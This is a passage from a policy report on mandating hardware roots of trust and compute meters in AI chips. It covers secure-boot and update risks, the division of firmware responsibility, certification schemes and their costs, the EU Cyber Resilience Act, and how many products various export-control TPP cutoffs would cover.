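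Revoking device identities can also hurt innocent owners. CI Plus LLP can revoke televisions if someone clones or steals their keys. If it revokes televisions by mistake, it may pay the manufacturer or its customers up to €25 per device, or up to €25 million for a million devices. It may also spare devices when the maker shows that a fix isn't technically or commercially feasible. A chip regulator would probably need a similar exception, though it would leave some untrustworthy chips in use.

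Flaws in permanent boot code are worse, because no update can rewrite that code. In 2019 a researcher disclosed a flaw of this kind, called checkm8, that affects the chips in iPhones from the 4s to the X. Apple could fix it only in new chips. If a camera maker had to replace five million units at an assumed $40 each, it would pay $200 million, more than ten times the seven-year budget. More likely, the regulator would stop trusting attestations from the affected chips and wait for them to wear out. Vendors can lower the risk by keeping the permanent code short and paying for outside review before production.

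Secure boot on cheap chips has a poor record against people with physical access. Researchers have defeated it on several microcontrollers, including Espressif's original ESP32 and Raspberry Pi's RP2350. Both companies later released revised silicon, but that didn't fix the chips already sold. A regulator should therefore treat secure boot on a $2 chip as an obstacle to casual tampering and expect little from it against a determined owner.

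Updates can also disable devices. In March 2025 a faulty Samsung update disabled some of its soundbars, and Samsung had to offer repairs. If an update disabled 0.1% of ten million cameras and each cost $40 to replace (both assumed), replacing them would cost $400,000. Vendors usually limit this risk by sending updates to a few devices first and keeping a working copy of the old firmware. Rollback protection can make that copy unusable, because a device can't run firmware older than the minimum version burned into its fuses. The vendor should raise the minimum only after the new firmware has proved reliable.

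Devices that are rarely online, such as cameras on closed networks, factory robots and laptops left unused for a year, can't receive fixes or send reports. Assuming 5% of 100 million devices miss a monthly report, the regulator would have five million missing reports to explain, nearly all with innocent causes. Disabling devices that miss reports would push owners to connect them, but it would also break equipment that works offline for good reasons. Allowing long gaps between reports is cheaper and safer, but it lets a cheat avoid detection by staying offline.

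### Who signs and updates a low-end product

Apple is responsible for the iPhone's chip, firmware and updates, but four companies may share that work for a cheap camera. One designs the neural processor, a chip vendor builds it into a system-on-chip, a board maker adapts the start-up software, and a brand sells the finished camera. None of them can do all the work alone, so a mandate would have to divide responsibility among them.

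| Company | What it controls | What a mandate might require |
|---|---|---|
| Core designer | The neural processor's counters | Counters that ordinary software can't reset |
| Chip vendor | Permanent boot code and low-level firmware | Signing and supporting the root of trust and meter |
| Board maker | Fuse settings and start-up software | Burning in the right keys and locking test connections |
| Brand | The product's software and its link to customers | Delivering updates and answering for devices that fail checks |

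Handovers between these companies cause failures. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI. AMI had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST" and expected each manufacturer to replace it, but many did not, and the private half of the key had leaked.

The chip vendor is probably the best choice to sign the governance firmware, because it knows the hardware and its signature can cover hundreds of brands' products. But it usually can't send updates directly to finished devices, so it relies on the brands to deliver them. Brands often receive the firmware as a finished file that they can't repair themselves. Devices may therefore go without fixes if the vendor stops issuing them or the brand closes.

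Both the vendor and the device's "owner" sign Caliptra's firmware, so they share control over it. In a data centre the owner is the cloud company. For a camera it would presumably be the brand, which could then hold back a faulty update but could also block a necessary one. If a third party held a spare brand key, updates would still be possible after the brand closed, but the key could also leak from the third party.

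Large customers can force suppliers to cooperate. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in most chips for their data centres. The cheap camera market has no buyer that powerful, so a government would have to impose the division of duties. Its authority over the companies that sign the firmware may also be limited. Rockchip and Espressif are Chinese, so a US mandate covering products with their chips would depend on firmware that Chinese companies sign.

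## Choosing a certification scheme and pricing it

Under the two main government-backed schemes, a first security certificate for a root of trust costs roughly $80,000–305,000 and takes about a year or more. The cost works out to 1–3 cents per chip for a vendor that sells ten million chips, but $0.80–3.05 for one that sells 100,000. Large phone chipmakers already pay for some of this testing. For a small edge-chip vendor, certification could cost more than the silicon, so it matters much more whether one certificate can cover several chips.

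### What a certificate shows

Buyers normally avoid products with weak security, but the features a mandate requires constrain the buyer. A vendor whose meter is easy to defeat might therefore lose no customers, and might even gain some, so a regulator needs someone other than the vendor to test the chip.

Good engineers also miss vulnerabilities. NCC Group found 26 in its review of a pre-release version of Caliptra. It had looked for ways to bypass the firmware check, leave measurements out of the record, and extract the device's secret through side channels. The developers fixed the problems before the report came out.

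A certificate shows that one version of a product passed a defined set of tests on a certain date. The tests may cover only part of the product. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation from the European standards bodies, warns about this partial coverage for certified secure elements. Likewise, a regulator can learn nothing from a root-of-trust certificate about a neural processor outside the tested area.

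Laboratories also miss flaws. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed a side-channel weakness in Infineon's security chips that let someone with physical access recover a signing key. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level evaluations. Laboratories test only the samples they receive, and a dishonest chip vendor could build a meter that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests this way, using software that detected the test.

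None of the schemes below has a standard test for a compute meter, so someone would have to write a protection profile, a document that lists the security requirements for one type of product. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, charges 30,000 kronor (about $3,000) to approve one, or nothing if a product is being certified at the same time (*Charges and Fees*, 2025). Getting vendors and laboratories to agree on the contents would probably take much longer and cost much more.

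### Five schemes compared

Conversions here assume 10 kronor to the dollar and $1.15 to the euro.

| Scheme | What it tests | Attackers it assumes | Cost of a first certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptography, key handling, self-tests and physical protection | No graded attacker; fixed requirements at four levels | $200,000 or more | 12–18 months (estimated) |
| Common Criteria and EUCC | The security functions that the vendor lists | Five grades of testing, up to attackers with high skill and resources | $80,000–305,000 | 12–24 months |
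| SESIP | Functions of a connected device's chip, such as secure boot, updates and attestation | Similar grades, at five levels | $40,000–120,000 at levels 2–3 (assumed) | 3–6 months (assumed) |
| PSA Certified | A chip's root of trust, including secure boot and attestation | Software attacks at level 2, physical attacks too at level 3 | $40,000–120,000 at levels 2–3 (assumed) | 3–6 months (assumed) |
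| Open Compute Project SAFE | Design and source code of hardware and firmware | Agreed for each review | $100,000–250,000 (assumed) | About two months for Caliptra |

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the laboratory's report. In 2026, NIST charges $16,000–19,000 for a full review, depending on the security level. The lowest of these fees has doubled since 2020. NIST charges another $5,500 to validate the module's source of random numbers, which brings the government fees at level 2 to $22,500. That is about a ninth of the total cost, including the laboratory and consultants, which can easily reach $200,000 according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*.

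This scheme fits a mandate rather poorly. It checks that a module does its cryptography correctly and includes some checks on the module's own firmware. But it doesn't require a laboratory to try to break the whole chip's secure boot by any available means, as a dishonest owner would.

Common Criteria is an international standard that comes closer to that. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists what the product protects, and the laboratory tests those claims. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7, reflects how much design evidence the laboratory examines. A second scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, reflects how strong an attacker the product must resist. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. For governance, the AVA_VAN level matters more than the EAL because the chip's owner has physical access to it.

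EUCC is the EU's version of Common Criteria, and certificates have been available since February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which correspond to attackers of different capability, according to *EUCC* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. "High" starts at vulnerability analysis level AVA_VAN.3.

Bauer Group's *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)*, a company's compliance guide, estimates €15,000–50,000 for writing the security target, €50,000–200,000 for an EAL3–4 evaluation and €5,000–15,000 in certification fees. The total is €70,000–265,000, or about $80,000–305,000. These are rough figures from a weak source, and the certification fees look slightly low. CSEC charges 205,000 kronor (about $20,500) for an EAL4 certificate, including the application and a check against a protection profile, plus 10,000 kronor a year to monitor the certificate under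 a five-year contract.

The same guide puts the whole process at 12–24 months. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months* advertises a much faster evaluation, but it is a sales page that describes the best case and probably leaves out the vendor's preparation.

SESIP and PSA Certified are lighter schemes for connected devices. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, developed SESIP, and Arm and several laboratories founded PSA Certified. At the lowest level of each, the vendor mostly assesses itself. At higher levels, a laboratory attacks the product for a limited time. Laboratories quote their prices privately, so the figures in the table are placeholders. Both schemes already cover secure boot and attestation. Espressif has a level 2 PSA certificate for its ESP32-C6, so laboratory testing is possible even for very cheap chips.

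SAFE is a review programme for data-centre hardware. The vendor hires an approved security firm, which reads the source code and publishes a short signed report containing the hash of the firmware it reviewed. A governance verifier could compare that hash with the one in a chip's attestation. Vendors don't have to wait in a government queue, but no government body checks the reviewer.

SESIP or PSA Certified at level 2 or 3 is probably the best starting point for a low-cost chip. EUCC at the "high" level would give stronger evidence that the chip can resist a determined owner, at perhaps three times the price.

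### The FIPS queue

ABI Research allows 18–30 months for a FIPS certificate and describes a wait of nearly two years before a review can begin, but that wait is out of date. In slides from a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules on NIST's list of modules in process in September 2025, and only seven certificates issued in August and September. The slides also included a target of eliminating the queue by mid-2026. The list instead grew to 295 modules by 28 June 2026, according to *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates. By 24 November it had fallen to 182, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

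Only 12 of the 174 modules that NIST names were waiting for a review to start. Eight had reached this stage within the previous four weeks. The other four are SK hynix storage drives that have waited since 2025, possibly because nobody has paid the fee.

Waiting used to take up most of the time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel network module reached the final stage in May 2026 after 341 days on the list, including 250 days before its review began. For an AWS security engine, sec-certs gives a total of 377 days, including 329 days of waiting. Active work therefore took 91 days for the Intel module and 48 for the AWS engine.

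Recent cases are faster but can still take more than six months. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports that the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year. On 24 November, 189 days later, the module was still in the comment stage. For now, six to nine months at NIST is a sensible allowance. Adding an assumed six to nine months for preparation and laboratory work gives the 12–18 months in the table.

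The queue could easily return. Lawlor estimates that about 15 people work on the whole programme. If a mandate sent them 200 new chip designs in a year, the present list would more than double.

Qualcomm and Apple already pay for FIPS validation. The list has seven entries for cryptographic parts of Qualcomm's chips and two for the hardware key store in Apple silicon. For these companies, most of the added cost would come from tests that FIPS does not include.

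### Reusing a certificate

A vendor can put the same root of trust into many chips, so its evaluation is a good candidate for reuse. Under Common Criteria, this is done through composite evaluation, in which one laboratory tests the block and writes a report for later evaluators, who then concentrate on how the larger chip connects to it. The EU's recommended protection profiles already include one for a secure subsystem inside a system-on-chip.

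The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) now lets certification bodies certify, case by case, a whole series of products that share the same functional basis. It also lets laboratories reuse the results of earlier audits of a design office or factory. CSEC offers discounts for similar products, based on the time it expects to save.

FIPS similarly lets a vendor certify a block as a "sub-chip" module and later move it to another chip. NIST charges $2,500 for the move. Several entries on the current list are sub-chip modules.

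However, a chipmaker that uses an open design still has to apply for a certificate. The Caliptra project's slides describe its design as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", which means that a chipmaker should be able to get a certificate for a chip that contains it.

Three kinds of change can reopen an evaluation:

- **Manufacturing process.** The same logic has a different physical layout at 22 nm than at 5 nm, so it may leak different side-channel signals. The source of random noise changes too.
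- **Firmware.** A new version has a new hash, and a small change can break a protection that the laboratory tested.
- **Integration.** A debug port, reset line or shared power supply in the new chip may give an attacker a way into a block that was secure in the old one.

EUCC divides changes into minor and major. The certification body handles a minor change with a maintenance report and leaves the certificate in place. A change that may weaken the assurance is major and requires re-evaluation. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. CSEC charges 20,000 kronor to consider a change, plus the cost of its work, up to the original certification fee. The laboratory charges separately.

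The European Commission lists a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This makes sense because such a fix alters security-critical code, but it gives vendors a reason to delay fixes. EUCC has a procedure for assessing a vendor's patch process, which should help vendors that plan ahead. NIST is cheaper, charging $2,500 to review a fix for a known vulnerability. A regulator should probably let vendors ship urgent fixes before finishing the paperwork, since waiting would leave known flaws in millions of devices.

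### Ten chips, separately and on a shared block

A vendor might have ten related edge chips, all made on the same process. Using ABI Research's figure, each full FIPS certificate would cost $200,000. Moving the block to another chip would cost $35,000: $2,500 for NIST's review, $2,500 to update the random-number validation and an assumed $30,000 for the laboratory.

| | Certified separately | On a shared block |
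|---|---|---|
| First chip | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Nine more chips | $1,800,000 | $315,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $515,000 |
| Average per design | $200,000 | $51,500 |
| Per chip, if each design sells 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.52 |
| Per chip, if each design sells ten million | $0.02 | $0.005 |

Sharing saves about three-quarters of the cost. If one of the ten chips used a different process, it might need a fuller evaluation costing $122,500 ($22,500 in NIST fees and an assumed $100,000 for the laboratory). The total would rise to $602,500, still less than a third of the cost of separate certificates.

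Firmware fixes add to this. If the laboratory charges an assumed $10,000 to check one fix to the shared firmware, and NIST charges $2,500 for each of the ten certificates, the fix costs $35,000. One fix a year for seven years costs $245,000.

The main drawback of sharing is that one flaw affects all ten products. Infineon's weakness spread this way, through a cryptographic library that the company used in many certified chips. For vendors with small sales, the saving is probably worth the risk, because many of them couldn't afford ten good evaluations and would buy poor ones instead.

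### What the EU already requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security rules for nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

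A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same 24- and 72-hour deadlines, but manufacturers have a month to submit the final report.

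How a manufacturer proves compliance depends on the product's class:

| Product | Class | Attacker it must resist | How the manufacturer proves compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished phone | Ordinary | Depends on the product's risks | Self-assessment |
| Processor, microcontroller or custom chip with security functions | Important, Class I | AVA_VAN.1 or no stated grade, in the draft standard for processors | Self-assessment if it follows an approved EU standard; otherwise an outside assessor or a certificate |
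| Tamper-resistant processor or microcontroller | Important, Class II | AVA_VAN.2–3 | Outside assessor or certificate |
| Secure element | Critical | AVA_VAN.4 or higher | Outside assessor, or a certificate if the EU makes one compulsory |

*EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* describes the assessment routes for the two "important" classes. The definitions come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), under which a product's core function decides its class, so a phone doesn't move into Class I just because it contains a Class I processor. Apple doesn't sell its phone chips separately, so they would presumably be assessed only as part of the phone.

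Some edge accelerators may also fall outside Class I, which covers chips whose security functions help protect other products, networks or services. An accelerator without such functions would probably be an ordinary product, but adding a root of trust to satisfy a governance mandate could move it into Class I and bring extra European paperwork.

For most Class I chips, the cheap route depends on unfinished standards. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) is still a draft, due for publication on 10 February 2027, ten months before the main obligations apply. If the standard is late, or the EU doesn't formally recognise it in time, vendors will have to pay for outside assessment or certification, and laboratories could become very busy.

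When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated total compliance costs of up to about €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the Act to reduce the cost of security incidents to companies by €180–290 billion a year. The 2% figure is an average across everything from baby monitors to business software, so it is a poor guide to the cost for any one chip. On a $30 part, 2% would be 60 cents, several times the cost of the silicon for a root of trust.

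### How much of a mandate the Act would cover

| Part of a governance mandate | Covered by the Act and its draft standards? |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Largely; the draft processor standard has requirements for secure start-up and updates |
| Fixing vulnerabilities | Yes, for at least five years for most products |
| Attestation | Partly; the draft covers identifying and authenticating a chip, but proof for outsiders is an optional service |
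| Metering | No |
| Resistance to the owner | Only against basic attacks in Class I |

The draft covers "untrusted end-users", meaning owners who might attack their own devices, in cases where a device restricts certain features. A governance mandate fits that description well. But the draft requires only AVA_VAN.1 protection, the weakest grade. CENELEC's separate draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), covers AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3. A regulator who wanted either of those higher grades would put every affected chip in Class II, where self-assessment isn't available.

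A mandate would also partly conflict with the draft European processor standard, under which the operating system or another component is expected to let users opt out of secure updates and of reporting security events. Unless the mandate overrode both opt-outs for its own firmware and reports, some owners would use them.

Roughly half of a first-time vendor's seven-year budget of $8–16 million could overlap with the cost of complying with the Act. If the Act led the vendor to add a root of trust, it would already be paying $4–8 million for integration ($1–2 million), boot firmware ($0.5–1 million) and five years of updates ($2.5–5 million). The rest of the budget, along with the meter and stronger physical protection, would be new spending. The saving could be smaller, because the Act doesn't require a separate root of trust and a vendor might comply with something simpler. There would be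 no saving for a vendor that doesn't sell in Europe.

### Self-declaration for cheap chips

A regulator could let vendors of cheap chips test their own products and sign a declaration. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a technology trade association, supported self-assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, calling it vital for covering so many kinds of device and pairing it with strict market surveillance. If self-testing costs an assumed $20,000 per design and a laboratory certificate costs $200,000, self-testing saves the vendor $180,000. That is $1.80 per chip if the design sells 100,000 units, but under 2 cents if it sells ten million. The case for self-declaration therefore depends more on sales volume than on the chip's price, and a $2 chip that sells in the tens of millions can easily bear the cost of a laboratory test.

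Self-declaration would let through bad chips from both honest and dishonest vendors. Some honest vendors would approve weak designs because they lack the skill to attack them. The unreplaced AMI test keys are a typical example, and a laboratory looking for known keys could have caught them. Other vendors would lie, for example by declaring secure boot without burning the fuses that switch it on.

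Laboratory testing would catch many weak designs but not all, as Infineon's case shows. It is less effective against fraud, because a vendor can send good samples and sell different chips, or change the firmware after the test.

Penalties alone would probably not deter fraud in either system. Cheating pays unless:

chance of being caught × penalty > money saved by cheating

A vendor that never builds a root of trust saves at least $1.7–3.5 million in one-off costs. If inspectors catch 5% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed $34–70 million to deter cheating. The maximum fine for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements is €15 million (about $17 million) or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the maximum is $17 million, so inspectors would have to catch 10–20% of cheats. Many small vendors couldn't pay that much, so a ban on sales might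 worry them more than a fine.

Checking 15% of designs at $50,000 each (both assumed) would cost $7,500 per design on average. With $20,000 for the vendor's own testing, the total is $27,500 per design, or 86% less than certifying every design. The most practical arrangement for cheap chips is probably a laboratory certificate for the shared root of trust, a self-declaration for each chip that uses it, and spot checks on finished products. Inspectors should buy these from ordinary shops, because samples from the vendor may not match what customers receive.

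## Counting the products and vendors under each cutoff

A mandate with a cutoff of TPP 4,800 and no data-centre limit would cover roughly 13 million chips a year. A cutoff of 1,600 would add many gaming graphics cards and raise the total to about 46 million. A cutoff of 300 would add flagship phones and many new laptops, bringing the total to around 550 million, and a rule for every neural processor would cover about 1.8 billion. These totals rest on assumed sales figures, so only their order of magnitude is reliable. The number of chip designers covered grows much more slowly until the rule extends to every neural processor, which brings in most makers of cheap edge chips.

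### The thresholds in force

Export class 3A090 has two tiers, each with two ways in. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets them out in full:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
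| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

The rules are looser for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Below a TPP of 4,800, these chips fall outside both tiers, whatever their density. At 4,800 or more they are in the class, but exporters may be able to use one of two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, instead of applying for a licence. Phone chips would fall outside both tiers even without the looser rules, because none has a TPP near 1,600. The looser rules mainly benefit gaming cards and desktop AI computers.

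Marketing can determine whether a chip falls in the controlled class, even when two chips are nearly identical. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, and its GeForce RTX 4070, a gaming card, use the same 294.5-square-millimetre die with different parts switched on. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 has similar figures, about 1,864 and 6.3, but is outside the class because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

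Later rules have changed the licensing around these thresholds. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists new licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, but no change to the per-chip thresholds.

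The November rule also applies TPP to whole data centres, requiring a licence when one provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals about 760 H100s, or 37,500 laptop NPUs with a TPP of 320 each, although the laptop NPUs wouldn't count because the rule covers only chips in the controlled classes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to keep these companies from getting enough computing to train or run advanced models. A limit on total TPP serves that aim without covering small devices, so it is an alternative to lowering the per-chip cutoff.

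### TPP of products on sale

The table converts makers' advertised speeds into TPP. Nvidia advertises the speed of its recent cards in sparse 4-bit operations, so their TPP is the advertised figure divided by two and multiplied by four.

| Product | Advertised speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | 3,352 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 6,704 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D, gaming card for China | 2,375 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 4,750 |
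| Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, robot computer | 2,070 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 4,140 |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro, games console | 300 TOPS, 8-bit | 2,400 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, desktop AI computer | 1,000 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 2,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070, gaming card | 988 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 1,976 |
| Intel Arc B580, gaming card | 233 TOPS, 8-bit | 1,864 |
| Axelera Metis, edge accelerator | 214 TOPS, 8-bit | 1,712 |
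| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, gaming card | 759 TOPS, sparse 4-bit | 1,518 |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3, fastest laptop versions | 180 TOPS for the whole chip, 8-bit | 1,440 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V, fastest laptop versions | 120 TOPS for the whole chip, 8-bit | 960 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite, laptop NPU | 80 TOPS, 8-bit | 640 |
| Samsung Exynos 2500, flagship phone NPU | 59 TOPS, 8-bit (assumed) | 472 |
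| Sony PlayStation 5, games console | 10.3 trillion operations per second, 32-bit | 329 |
| Copilot+ PC minimum, laptop NPU | 40 TOPS, 8-bit | 320 |
| Apple A17 Pro, flagship phone NPU | 35 TOPS, 8-bit (assumed) | 280 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super, robot computer | 67 TOPS, sparse 8-bit | 268 |
| Hailo-8, edge accelerator | 26 TOPS, 8-bit | 208 |
| Hailo-10H, edge accelerator | 40 TOPS, 4-bit | 160 |
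| Samsung Exynos 1580, mid-range phone NPU | 14.7 TOPS, 8-bit (assumed) | 118 |
| Rockchip RK3588, system-on-chip | 6 TOPS, 8-bit | 48 |
| Google Coral, edge accelerator | 4 TOPS, 8-bit | 32 |

Some of these products are close to a cutoff. The RTX 5090 D is 50 points under 4,800 because Nvidia slowed it down to fit the export rules. The RTX 5060 Ti is 82 points under 1,600, while the B580, which launched at a much lower price, is above it. Like the export rules, a mandate would give designers a reason to aim just below its cutoff. Laptop chip designers could reduce performance only so far, because an NPU with a TPP under 300 runs at less than 37.5 TOPS and would lose the Copilot+ label.

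The PlayStation 5, a console from 2020, is on the list although it has no neural processor. A cutoff of 300 would cover it because TPP measures multiply-and-add arithmetic, which graphics cores do for games as well as for AI.

### How the same chip gets different scores

A TPP calculated from a chip's advertised TOPS can be several times too high. The DGX Spark, a desktop computer, is advertised at 1,000 TOPS, but that figure is for sparse 4-bit operations. Its dense figure is 500 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 500 × 4 = 2,000. Treating the advertised figure as dense 8-bit operations would give a TPP of 8,000, well above the main export threshold.

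Apple doesn't state a bit length for its TOPS figures. Its older figure of 11 TOPS for the M1 family fits Bryngelson's measurement of about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A17 Pro's 35 TOPS is more likely an 8-bit figure, since it is roughly twice the previous year's figure for a similar design. If it were a 16-bit figure, the TPP would be 560 instead of 280, and the NPU alone would exceed a cutoff of 300.

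Many small accelerators also mix formats, storing a model's weights in 4 bits but multiplying them by 8-bit data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition counts this as an 8-bit operation because it uses the bit length of the larger input. The Hailo-10H's TPP is 160 if its advertised speed is for 4-bit weights and 4-bit data, but it would be 320 if the data had 8 bits. A regulator would need to ask for the input formats along with the TOPS.

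Adding up all the processing units, as the rule requires, greatly raises the TPP of laptop chips. Intel's 120 TOPS for the Core Ultra 200V consists of 48 from the NPU, 67 from the graphics cores and 5 from the processor cores. This gives the whole chip a TPP of 960, compared with 384 for the NPU alone. In the Series 3 chips, the NPU contributes only 50 of the 180 TOPS. Their whole-chip TPP is 1,440, already only 10% below the 1,600 line.

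It is less clear what counts as a separate unit inside a graphics card. Nvidia's cards have matrix units for AI and ordinary cores that also multiply and add. The ordinary cores in the RTX 5090 D perform about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 3,350. Adding this to the 4,750 from the matrix units would put the card far over 4,800, so Nvidia evidently doesn't add them. A mandate with a low cutoff would have to specify whether to add the two figures, because doing so would lift the RTX 5060 Ti over 1,600.

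### Whether density separates small chips from data-centre chips

Regulators might try to exclude phones by basing the cutoff on performance density instead of TPP. The table shows whether this would work for eight chips. Apple hasn't published a speed for the A19 Pro, so its TPP in the table is an assumed 350, with 280 for the NPU, as in the A17 Pro, and 70 for the graphics cores.

| Chip | Intended use | TPP | Area, mm² | Density |
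|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Data centre | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
| Axelera Metis | Edge | 1,712 | About 144 | 11.9 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 |
| Nvidia L4 | Data centre | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V | Laptop | 960 | About 186 | 5.2 |
| Apple A19 Pro | Phone | 350 (assumed) | 98.6 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | Data centre | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia T4 | Data centre | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 |

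No density cutoff (last column) separates the data-centre chips from the rest. The phone chip is denser than the H20, which Nvidia sold to Chinese data centres, and almost twice as dense as the T4, an older card for running models in the cloud. Density mostly depends on how much of a chip's area does AI arithmetic and how modern its manufacturing process is, and phone makers buy the newest processes first.

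Density therefore works only in combination with a minimum TPP, as in the export rules. Even there it leaves gaps. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 in one part of 3A090.b, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 in the other, so it fits neither. (Washington imposed a licence requirement on it separately in April 2025.)

Density is also undefined for chips made on the oldest processes, because applicable die area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that chipmakers adopted at around 16 nm. Espressif's ESP32-S3 microcontroller uses a 40 nm process with flat transistors, so its applicable area is zero. The same is true of many other cheap edge chips. If a regulator treated an undefined density as a pass, a vendor could avoid the rule by using an old process.

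### Units sold under each cutoff

The sales figures below are assumed round numbers, close to 2025 levels. They are for a mandate that covers all uses, and they count the whole chip rather than the NPU alone. The last column includes every chip at 300 or above, plus any slower chip with an NPU.

| Product group | TPP 4,800 | TPP 1,600 | TPP 300 | Any neural processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerators | 11 million | 12 million | 12 million | 12 million |
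| Gaming graphics chips | 1 million | 29 million | 65 million | 65 million |
| Consoles, desktop AI computers and cars | 1 million | 5 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Laptops and desktops without gaming graphics | 0 | 0 | 100 million | 150 million |
| Phones | 0 | 0 | 320 million | 1,000 million |
| Tablets, televisions, cameras and small devices | 0 | 0 | 20 million | 500 million |
| Total | 13 million | 46 million | 547 million | 1,787 million |

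The figure for gaming graphics at 1,600 assumes that 60% of 40 million desktop cards and 20% of 25 million laptop graphics chips are fast enough. Many laptop chips fall just short of the cutoff. For example, Nvidia advertises its RTX 5070 for laptops at 798 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 1,596. If 40% of desktop cards qualified instead of 60%, the total at this cutoff would fall by only 8 million.

The count rises from tens of millions to hundreds of millions as the cutoff falls from 1,600 to 300, mostly because of phones. A cutoff of 800 would cover nearly all gaming graphics chips and perhaps 60 million laptops, for a total of about 140 million, but probably few phones. The Exynos 2500's NPU is at 472, and recent iPhones are at about 350 if their graphics cores are counted. Qualcomm doesn't publish comparable figures for its phone chips, so some of its flagships could be higher than they appear.

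If the rules counted only the NPU, the total at the 300 cutoff would fall by about half, to roughly 280 million chips, which is still six times as many as at 1,600. The assumed 320 million phones consist of 200 million iPhones and 120 million Android flagships. Based on the A17 Pro's figure of 280, all the iPhones would fall below the cutoff. So would about 40 million of the laptops and desktops and most of the consoles.

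Any fixed cutoff would also cover more products each year. Intel's fastest thin-laptop chips went from a TPP of 960 in late 2024 to 1,440 in early 2026. Another 50% rise would take them to 2,160, so a cutoff of 1,600 that at first excluded ordinary laptops would begin to cover them. Phones are further below the cutoff, but the Neural Engine in Apple's phone chips went from 11 TOPS in 2020 to 35 in 2023. A legislator who wants to exclude phones permanently would have to raise the cutoff regularly or exempt phones by name.

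The count under the lowest cutoff also depends on how the rule defines an AI chip. The ESP32-S3 is a borderline case because it has extra instructions that speed up small models but no separate neural processor. Many ordinary processors are also borderline, and a broad definition could add billions of microcontrollers to the 1.8 billion chips in the table.

### How many companies design the chips

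There is no complete register of AI chip designers. The nearest official list is of designers the US government has approved under its export rules. Foundries must presume that many advanced chips are controlled, and one way to overcome that presumption is a declaration from an approved designer. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026. The list will help identify companies that use advanced processes, but it will cover few makers of 22 or 28 nm edge chips, because they have no reason to apply.

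The companies below have all designed chips with dedicated AI hardware. Their number is a minimum.

| Headquarters | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
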